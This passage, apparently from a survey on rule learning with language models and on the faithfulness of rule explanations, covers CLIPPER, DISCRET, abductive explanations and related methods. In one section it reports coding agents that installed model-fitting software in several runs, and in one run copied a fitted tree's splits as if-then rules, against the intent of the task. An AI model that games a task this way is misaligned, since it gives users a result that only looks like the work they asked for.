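Background knowledge helps most with text. Kumar and colleagues ran CLIPPER and SLIPPER on five text datasets, covering spam and reviews, and allowed both to test only whether a word occurs. With 750 training texts, CLIPPER's error was 16.4 percent and SLIPPER's was 26.0 percent. Part of the gap comes from a dataset of YouTube comments on which SLIPPER got worse with more data. But a language model can also use the fact that "awful" and "dreadful" mean much the same thing, while SLIPPER has to learn about each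 word separately. On a collection of economics abstracts whose labels appeared after the model's training ended, CLIPPER could also use patterns in the raw text, which SLIPPER could not, and its error was 6.9 percent against SLIPPER's 8.4 percent.

### Rules copied from a fitted tree

You can't tell from a finished rule whether its thresholds came from knowledge or from a fitting algorithm. Kumar and colleagues discovered this when they gave the whole task to general-purpose coding agents, which could examine all 250 training cases and run their own programs. They wanted each agent to study the data and write readable rules, but in 10 of 24 runs, an agent using the OpenAI model Sol instead installed software for training standard models. In one of these runs, it fitted a decision tree and copied the splits into its answer as if-then rules.

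The copied rules met the written requirements and worked well. After Kumar and colleagues explicitly banned copying, Sol's average error on seven datasets rose from 20.7 to 22.9 percent. Thresholds fitted to the data were apparently better than those the model chose by inspection, even with only 250 cases.

CLIPPER's loop helped smaller models more. Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite had an error of 26.8 percent as a general-purpose agent and 23.5 percent inside CLIPPER. A full CLIPPER training run with this model cost about four cents. The choice of model inside the loop mattered less, since the errors of six models were all within 1.5 percentage points of each other.

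### Asking for one rule, a whole set or a tree

When the model wrote its whole rule set in one function (the last row of the comparison with SLIPPER), the error at 1,200 cases was 24.8 percent, compared with 22.4 percent for CLIPPER's loop with the same tool. Writing one rule at a time seems to help, but the two versions differ in other ways too. The loop draws a new sample every round, while the single function comes from 100 cases however large the training set is. That would explain why the single function's error stops falling. The program also accepts or rejects the function as a whole, so one bad answer leaves only the default prediction.

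The choice of loop, whether to remove covered cases after each rule or reweight them, matters much less. Kumar and colleagues got an error of 22.5 percent at 1,200 cases with removal, almost the same as with reweighting.

CLIPPER's developers also compared it with RuleChef, a system by Kovács, Verdha and Recski in which a language model writes a small set of rules and then revises them to correct mistakes. The task was to sort bank customers' questions into five categories. With 200 training questions, RuleChef's error rate was 39.7 percent and CLIPPER's was 8.0 percent. RuleChef's revisions usually replaced its first rules with one broad text pattern per category, and the resulting rules applied to only about half of the test questions. CLIPPER's developers ran RuleChef themselves, but with its published script and settings.

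Other researchers have asked language models for whole decision trees without showing them any cases. In a method by Knauer and colleagues, the model writes the tree in one answer, while in one by Carrasco, Urrutia and Abeliuk, it makes a separate decision at each split. Qiu and colleagues tested both methods on eight datasets. The trees written in one answer had an average accuracy of 62.6 percent and did better on six of the eight. The trees built split by split averaged 56.4 percent, and on the diabetes data they took 17 minutes to build, compared with 44 seconds for the other method. Qiu and colleagues had to recreate the split-by-split method from its description, so their version may perform worse than the original. Still, their results give no reason to think a language model chooses better conditions when it picks them one at a time.

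They also claim that language models write single-condition rules better than tree paths. They asked Qwen2.5-72B for sets of rules and sets of paths with the same total number of conditions. With four conditions, the rules averaged 50.7 percent accuracy and the paths 39.5 percent. With three, the rules averaged 41.6 percent and the paths 38.4 percent.

Their accuracy measure favours single conditions, though. For each case, it takes the share of correct predictions among the rules that apply, and it counts the case as 0 if none apply. On the loan table, the two rules "if debt ≤ 40 then yes" and "if income ≥ 38 then yes" score 40 percent, because they are right about the four approved applicants and wrong about five others. The path "if debt ≤ 40 and income ≥ 38 then yes" also scores 40 percent, although it is never wrong, because the measure treats a case that the path doesn't cover the same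 as a wrong prediction. The experiment shows that single conditions cover more cases, which is true of rules from any source, but it provides little evidence that language models are bad at combining conditions.

### Stating a rule and following it

When a language model predicts outcomes itself, the rule it gives as its reason may not match its predictions. Garnelo and Czarnecki gave 60 labelled points with two numeric features to Claude Opus 4.6 and asked it to classify new points and state the rule it had used. They did this for 20 patterns, such as circles, spirals and chessboards. For six patterns, both the predictions and the stated rule were right. For four, the predictions were mostly right but the rule was wrong, so the model can't have been following it. For the other ten, both were wrong, and the model may or may not have been following its stated rule.

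The model's predictions for these patterns closely resembled those of methods that compare a new point with its nearest neighbours. On average, they agreed with a one-nearest-neighbour classifier at 91 percent of the points tested. A model that classifies by similarity uses no thresholds, so any rule it gives would be an approximation.

An earlier study, *LLMs model how humans induce logically structured rules* (Loo, Pavlick and Feiman, 2025), found much closer agreement between rules and predictions. It gave GPT-4 objects that varied in colour, shape and size, labelled according to a hidden rule such as "circle or blue". As GPT-4 saw more examples, it repeatedly stated a rule and labelled new objects. For 34 hidden rules built from "and", "or", "not" and exclusive-or, 96.3 percent of its labels agreed with the rule it had just stated. The simpler features probably explain much of the difference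 from Garnelo and Czarnecki's result. Three colours, three shapes and three sizes make only 27 kinds of object, so a short list can describe most patterns, whereas a spiral is hard to put into words.

Even so, GPT-4's final answer was equivalent to the true rule in only 44.1 percent of cases, compared with 82.4 percent for a Bayesian model that searches through combinations of logical operators. GPT-4 tended to string together features of the positive examples it had seen, which produced long, slightly wrong rules that still gave mostly correct labels. It did badly on all three exclusive-or rules that Loo and colleagues list, with answers that fit between 53 and 74 percent of the labels. The Bayesian model had an advantage on these because one of its built-in operators, "if and only if", expresses the same pattern. GPT-4 dates from 2023, and current models may well do better.

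CLIPPER makes its predictions by running the stated rules, so the predictions always match the rules. A wrong rule produces errors on the training data, and the program can then reject it or give it little weight in the vote.

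## Whether the finished rule is faithful

CLIPPER's rule explanations automatically match the predictions, but few others do. Most describe a separate model or come from a network the reader never sees, so they can be easy to read and still misdescribe the predictions.

### Three measures on the loan table

Fidelity is the share of cases for which the outcome in the explanation matches the model's prediction. Dasgupta, Frost and Moshkovitz (2022), in *Framework for Evaluating Faithfulness of Local Explanations*, define two further measures, which compare cases with one another. Let f be the model, x a case, A its explanation and z a random case. Then

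consistency(x) = P( f(z) = f(x), given that z has the same explanation as x )

sufficiency(x) = P( f(z) = f(x), given that z satisfies A )

Averaging over all cases gives a score for the whole explanation method. For a single anchor, sufficiency is the same as precision.

We can compute all three for two ways of explaining the ten loan decisions. The first is a decision tree with a single test, debt ≤ 40, that predicts "yes" for applicants who pass and "no" for the rest. The second gives each applicant a rule with one condition. The four approved applicants get "debt ≤ 40, so yes", applicants 1 and 3 get "income < 38, so no", and the other four get "debt > 40, so no".

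| Explanation | Fidelity | Consistency | Sufficiency |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tree with one test | 0.80 | 0.73 | 0.73 |
| One condition per applicant | 1.00 | 1.00 | 0.87 |

The tree is wrong about applicants 1 and 3, so its fidelity is 0.8. Its consistency and sufficiency are equal, as in any tree, because each case satisfies only the path it follows.

With one condition per applicant, every stated outcome is right, and applicants with the same explanation always got the same decision. But applicants 1 and 3 also have debts of 40 or less, and the model declined them. The sufficiency of "debt ≤ 40, so yes" is therefore only 4/6. Someone who applied that rule to applicant 3 would wrongly expect an approval. Of the three measures, only sufficiency shows this problem.

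Dasgupta and colleagues ran Anchors on one income prediction from census data, using two precision targets. When the target was 0.5, Anchors gave the same rule to 2,364 test records, and 7,438 satisfied it. When the target was 0.95, the rule was longer, 53 records had the same rule, and 1,690 satisfied it. Consistency was 1.0 both times, while sufficiency rose from 0.95 to 0.98. One condition in the longer rule concerns a survey weight, the number of people that a record represents, which is not a plausible reason for a person's income.

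The scores also depend on the population. Dasgupta and colleagues split the census data into two groups with different shares of high earners and compared four explanation methods. Anchors was the most consistent in one group, at 0.934, while SHAP, which divides a prediction into contributions from each feature, was the most consistent in the other, at 0.885.

### DISCRET's argument for perfect consistency

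Wu and colleagues call DISCRET provably faithful because its design guarantees perfect consistency. Their argument has four steps.

1. Two cases with the same rule produce the same database query.
2. The database is fixed, so the same query retrieves the same group.
3. The same group has the same average outcomes with and without treatment.
4. DISCRET predicts only from those averages, so both cases get the same prediction.

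This is valid for the estimated effect of a yes-or-no treatment. The last step can fail when the treatment varies in amount, because DISCRET then averages the retrieved cases whose treatments are closest to that of the case being explained, so two people with the same rule and different doses can get different predictions.

The argument also proves less than the word "faithful" suggests. A lender could flip a coin for each applicant, approving on heads with the rule "income ≥ 20" and refusing on tails with the rule "income ≥ 21". If both rules are true of all ten applicants, the decisions are random, but everyone given the same rule gets the same decision, so consistency is 1. If the coin lands heads five times, sufficiency is 0.5, because each rule also covers the five applicants who got the opposite decision.

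DISCRET's rules are less arbitrary than that, but they have the same gap. The rule explains how DISCRET gets from the retrieved group to the estimate, but not why the network picked this rule for this infant. The network uses all the infant's features to pick the rule, so a feature that doesn't appear in the rule can still change the estimate by leading to a different rule. Sufficiency measures how much this matters, since it includes infants who satisfy the rule but were given a different one.

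High sufficiency doesn't make a prediction good either. A lender that approved everyone and explained every approval with the rule "income ≥ 20" would score 1 on both measures, so accuracy has to be tested separately.

### DISCRET's sufficiency scores

Wu and colleagues compared DISCRET's sufficiency with that of methods that explain TransTEE, a larger network without built-in explanations. LORE fits a small decision tree to artificial cases near the one being explained, then takes a rule from that tree. The distilled tree is a single tree trained to imitate TransTEE. EEEC is a collection of sentences for testing how the gender or race of the person mentioned affects the predicted mood. The score for race comes from another version of Wu and colleagues' paper.

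| Dataset | DISCRET | Anchors | LORE | Distilled tree |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| IHDP (premature infants) | 0.562 | 0.084 | 0.320 | 0.243 |
| TCGA (cancer genomics) | 1.000 | 0.125 | 0.034 | 0.529 |
| IHDP-C (treatment varies in amount) | 0.588 | 0.332 | 0.030 | 0.029 |
| News articles | 0.697 | 0.391 | 0.142 | 0.712 |
| EEEC, gender | 0.926 | 0.002 | 0.002 | 0.004 |
| EEEC, race | 0.996 | 0.011 | 0.002 | 0.013 |
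| Uganda satellite images | 0.104 | 0.221 | 0.265 | 0.198 |

DISCRET has the highest score on five of the seven tasks. But on IHDP, only about 56 percent of the infants who satisfy another infant's rule get a similar estimate, so a parent whose child fits the rule couldn't safely assume that the estimate fits too. On Uganda, DISCRET does worse than all three alternatives, even though its consistency there is 0.789 in one version of the paper and 1.00 in the other.

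Dasgupta and colleagues proved that a single tree should have equal consistency and sufficiency. The distilled tree's scores are equal on IHDP, EEEC and Uganda, but on News its consistency is 0.816 and its sufficiency is 0.712, and there are similar gaps on TCGA and IHDP-C. Something other than the definitions must be affecting these scores, so small differences between methods don't mean much.

### Why a unique rule scores zero

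DISCRET scores much higher on consistency than LORE, which scores 0.000 on every dataset, and Anchors, which never scores above 0.293. Wu and colleagues conclude that explanations added to a finished model are rarely faithful, but these scores may have a more mundane cause.

They use an estimator from Dasgupta and colleagues. A case's score is the share of the other cases in the sample with the same explanation that also have the same prediction. If five cases share a rule and four of them have the same prediction, each of those four scores 3/4. A case whose explanation no other case shares scores 0, because there is nothing to compare it with.

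Dasgupta and colleagues illustrate this with film reviews. One of their explainers highlights every word in the review. Its true consistency is 1, because identical reviews get identical predictions. But no two reviews in the sample were the same, so the estimate was 0. They also tested decision trees used as their own explanations, where the true score is again 1. The estimate was accurate for a tree with 64 leaves even on a small sample, but for a tree with 2,048 leaves it took 4,300 cases to reach 0.9.

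Unique rules are the most likely explanation for LORE's zeros. If many cases shared rules but had conflicting predictions, some pairs would still agree by chance, and the score would be low but not 0.000 every time. LORE's sufficiency of 0.320 on IHDP also shows that its rules often fit other infants with similar predictions. Its true consistency is unknown. A better estimator would not always help, because Dasgupta and colleagues prove that if every explanation is different, a method with a true score of 1 can be indistinguishable from one with a score of 0.5 on any finite sample.

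By the same reasoning, DISCRET's score of 1.00 requires nearly every case to share its rule with another. There are trillions of possible six-condition rules for IHDP and only 747 infants, so the network must be reusing a fairly small number of rules. The explanations are therefore less individual than they would be if each infant had a separate rule.

Unique rules could also explain DISCRET's consistency of 0.789 on Uganda, if about a fifth of the cases had one. But that score means at least 79 percent of the cases shared a rule with another case, so unique rules can't explain DISCRET's sufficiency of 0.104.

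Estimated effects are continuous, so Wu and colleagues sort predictions into buckets and treat two predictions as the same if they fall in the same bucket. With a boundary at 4.0, estimates of 3.99 and 4.01 count as different, while 3.01 and 3.99 may count as the same. Narrower buckets would tend to lower the scores of Anchors and LORE, because TransTEE can give every case a slightly different number. DISCRET's consistency would stay at 1 for shared rules, because cases with the same rule get the same effect estimate. The comparison therefore partly reflects the difference between the two kinds of model. In the Uganda data, where most outcomes have the same value, narrow buckets might also separate nearly equal predictions, which could explain part of DISCRET's low sufficiency.

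A more informative report would give the share of cases with unique rules, the score for the remaining cases, and the results for several bucket widths.

### Conditions that guarantee the prediction

The sufficient reasons that researchers in formal explanation look for meet a stricter standard. Izza, Ignatiev and colleagues (2023), in *Delivering Inflated Explanations*, start from a set S of features such that

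if z has the same values as x on every feature in S, then f(z) = f(x), for every possible z

and no feature can be dropped from S without losing the guarantee. They call such a set an abductive explanation. *Trustworthy Machine Learning through the Lens of Combinatorial Optimization* (2026) describes anchors as heuristic approximations of the same idea.

To find one, a program starts with all the features and tries deleting them one at a time. After each deletion, a logic solver searches for an input that matches the remaining values but gets a different prediction. If such an input exists, the program puts the feature back.

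For applicant 1, who has an income of 22, the program can delete the job and the debt, because the lender's three-leaf tree declines everyone with an income below 38. The income has to stay, so the explanation is "income = 22".

The order of deletion matters for applicant 2, whose income is 28 and debt is 45. If the program tries deleting the debt condition first, it ends with "income = 28". If it tries deleting the income condition first, it ends with "debt = 45". Both explanations are correct and neither contains anything unnecessary, but an applicant who saw only the first might raise their income and be surprised by another refusal.

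Siala and colleagues use similar checks to find redundant conditions in whole sets of rules. A condition is locally redundant if it follows from the rest of its rule. For example, if only adults can have a salary, "age > 10" follows from "salary > 0". A condition is globally redundant if removing it would extend the rule only to cases that other rules with the same outcome already cover. In the loan tree's path "debt ≤ 40 and income < 38, so no", the debt condition is globally redundant because the tree also declines everyone with debt above 40.

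They found that such conditions are common in trees. All 175 classification trees that they built with the standard library scikit-learn and finished checking within an hour had at least one globally redundant condition, and on average a third of the conditions were redundant. Of 177 trees from a program that searches for optimal ones, 135 had redundant conditions, and the average share in those trees was 10 percent. They checked one condition at a time, so it may not be possible to delete all the redundant ones together. Rule sets from the toolkit Orange had very few redundant conditions, but in about half of the pairs of rules with different outcomes, both rules could apply to the same case, so satisfying one rule didn't determine the prediction.

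A guarantee that covers every combination of feature values can also be too strict, because the rule may keep a condition only to exclude people who can't exist, such as someone unemployed with a high salary. Siala and colleagues therefore let the user supply facts about which combinations are possible.

### Widening the thresholds afterwards

"Income = 22" is a poor explanation because it covers few other applicants. Izza and colleagues widen each exact value into the largest range that keeps the guarantee and call the result an inflated explanation. For applicant 1, the range is all incomes below 38.

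They illustrate the method with a formula for student grades. The final score is the larger of two numbers, the mark for an optional project and

0.3 · quiz + 0.6 · exam + 0.1 · homework

All marks run from 0 to 10. A score of at least 9 earns an A, and a score of at least 7 but below 9 earns a B. One student has 5 for the quiz, 10 for the exam, 5 for the homework and 8 for the project, which gives a B.

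The program first tries to delete each feature. A quiz mark of 10 would raise the grade to an A, so the quiz stays. With the quiz fixed at 5, even perfect exam and homework marks give only 8.5, and the project mark of 8 keeps the grade from falling below a B. The program can therefore delete the exam and homework. The project stays, because a 10 would earn an A. This leaves "quiz = 5 and project = 8".

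Next, it widens the quiz mark into a range, in steps of 0.2. If the other two marks are perfect, the weighted score is 0.3 · quiz + 7, which stays below 9 for quiz marks up to 6.6. The quiz mark can fall to 0 because the project mark alone guarantees a B. The project mark can range from 7 to 8.8. The final rule is "quiz from 0 to 6.6 and project from 7 to 8.8, so B", which is more useful than a rule with only the two exact marks.

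Widening one range can leave less room to widen another. Suppose a lender approves anyone whose income exceeds their debt by at least 20, and an applicant has an income of 60 and a debt of 20. If we widen income first, we get "income ≥ 40 and debt ≤ 20". If we widen debt first, we get "income ≥ 60 and debt ≤ 40". We can't widen either rule further, yet they would lead a reader to quite different conclusions about how much income the lender requires. *Generalizing Logic-based Explanations for Machine Learning Classifiers via Optimization* (2026) proposes a more efficient way to widen the ranges, which finds each bound by optimisation instead of by small steps.

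### What the guarantee costs

For d features, the deletion method needs about d checks, but each check can be slow. Izza and colleagues explained random forests of 100 trees on 38 datasets. Each explanation took 7.1 seconds on average, ranging from 0.02 to 144 seconds between datasets. These times are practical, but the explanations were often long. They used an average of 2.2 of 9 features on loan data, 5.6 of 12 on income data, and 35.9 of 60 on sonar data. A rule with 36 conditions is too long for a person to take in, even if it is certain to hold.

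The method finds an explanation from which nothing can be removed, but not necessarily the shortest one. *Do Feature Interactions Break Explainability?* (2026) proves that finding the shortest explanation is Σ₂ᴾ-hard even for a restricted class of neural networks. Computer scientists believe such problems are even harder than NP-complete ones, which have no known fast general method.

Faithfulness is difficult to guarantee for neural networks. *Explaining, Fast and Slow* (2025) uses the same deletion procedure with a network verifier in place of the logic solver, and its guarantee covers only inputs within a set distance of the original. According to *Faster Verified Explanations for Neural Networks* (2025), explaining one image still takes about an hour for networks with tens of millions of parameters, even if their developers trained them to be easy to verify. *Provably Explaining Neural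 Additive Models* (2026) needs fewer checks because it covers only networks that add up the outputs of a separate small network for each feature. Its number of checks grows only with the logarithm of the number of features. But verifiers still can't handle state-of-the-art networks, so for those a sampled estimate such as an anchor's precision is the realistic option.

### Enforcing an agent's rules

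We can also test a rule by making the system follow it and seeing what changes. *Rule-Guided Reinforcement Learning Policy Evaluation and Improvement* (Tappler, Lopez-Miguel and colleagues, 2025) does this with LEGIBLE, a method for neural networks that have learned to play Pac-Man or drive in a simulator.

LEGIBLE records an agent's decisions over 600 episodes and uses RIPPER to learn rules about when the agent takes or avoids each action. It multiplies RIPPER's usual score, FOIL's gain, by an importance score from LIME to favour features that seem to influence the agent. It keeps only rules that are at least 90 percent accurate on separate decisions and apply at least 1 percent of the time.

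LEGIBLE then generalises each rule using symmetries that a person specified. In Pac-Man, "don't go north if there is a wall to the north" also becomes a rule for east, south and west. Finally, LEGIBLE forces the agent to obey the whole group of rules and compares its rewards with those it earns without them. If the rewards are significantly higher with the rules, the agent had a weakness that the rules corrected.

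Across the six Pac-Man levels, 8 to 16 percent of the rule groups revealed a weakness, compared with 0 to 4 percent of randomly generated rules. The driving results are less convincing, with rates of 5 to 16 percent and random rules revealing more weaknesses in three of the five environments. In one of those three, LEGIBLE's rate was 5 percent, and chance alone could produce nearly that rate at a significance threshold of 0.05.

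Combining the helpful rules improved the agents more than training them for twice as long did. On the largest Pac-Man level with power capsules, the average reward rose from 1,591 to 2,014 with the rules, but was 1,552 after longer training. In one highway environment, it rose from 48 to 194 with the rules, compared with 74 after longer training. At a simulated intersection, the gain was within the margin of error.

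These are real effects on behaviour, which neither consistency nor sufficiency can show. But they are evidence about the generalised rules, and a gain in reward means the agent was not already following them. For example, Tappler and colleagues found that one agent had learned to avoid walls in some directions only when several extra conditions also held. If the rewards stay the same, the agent may already follow the rule, or the rule may not matter. Neither result shows whether the network reached its original decisions for the reasons in the rule. The 90 percent accuracy requirement is the only direct check on how well the original rules describe the agent, and it measures fidelity.

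### Rules for a network's internal features

In *XNNTab*, Elhadri, Schlötterer and Seifert (2025) attach rules to a network's internal features. They train an ordinary network on a table, then train a sparse autoencoder, a second network that re-expresses the first one's internal signals as features meant to have one meaning each. XNNTab's prediction is a weighted sum of these features, so a reader can see exactly how much each one contributed.

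The features have no names, so Elhadri and colleagues use rules to describe them. For each feature, they collect the training cases that activate it most strongly and run the rule learner SkopeRules to separate those cases from the rest. They require a precision of 1.0, so every training case that satisfies the rule activates the feature strongly. Among the rules that qualify, they choose the one that covers the most of these cases.

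The rules can still miss many of the cases. In the income data, the rule "not married, education below 13 and capital gain at most 8,028" covers 76 percent of the people who strongly activate one feature. For another feature, the rule describes women aged 18 or younger who work at most 24.5 hours a week, and it covers only 24 percent. The feature also affects the predictions for the other 76 percent, who don't fit the description. In the spam data, the rules cover 31 to 56 percent.

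The number of features is another obstacle. Each rule has only two or three conditions on average, but a prediction about income involves about 29 active features, or roughly 63 conditions in total. A prediction about forest type involves 115 features and about 250 conditions. Spam is much easier because each email involves only three or four features.

Elhadri and colleagues call the model fully interpretable, while acknowledging that the rules are post hoc and that some features have none. The weighted sum describes the network's calculation exactly, but the rules are approximate labels for its terms, and high precision shows only that a label is right where it applies. A stronger test, which the published evaluation doesn't include, would replace every feature with its rule and count how often the prediction changed. This would measure the fidelity of the explanation people read.
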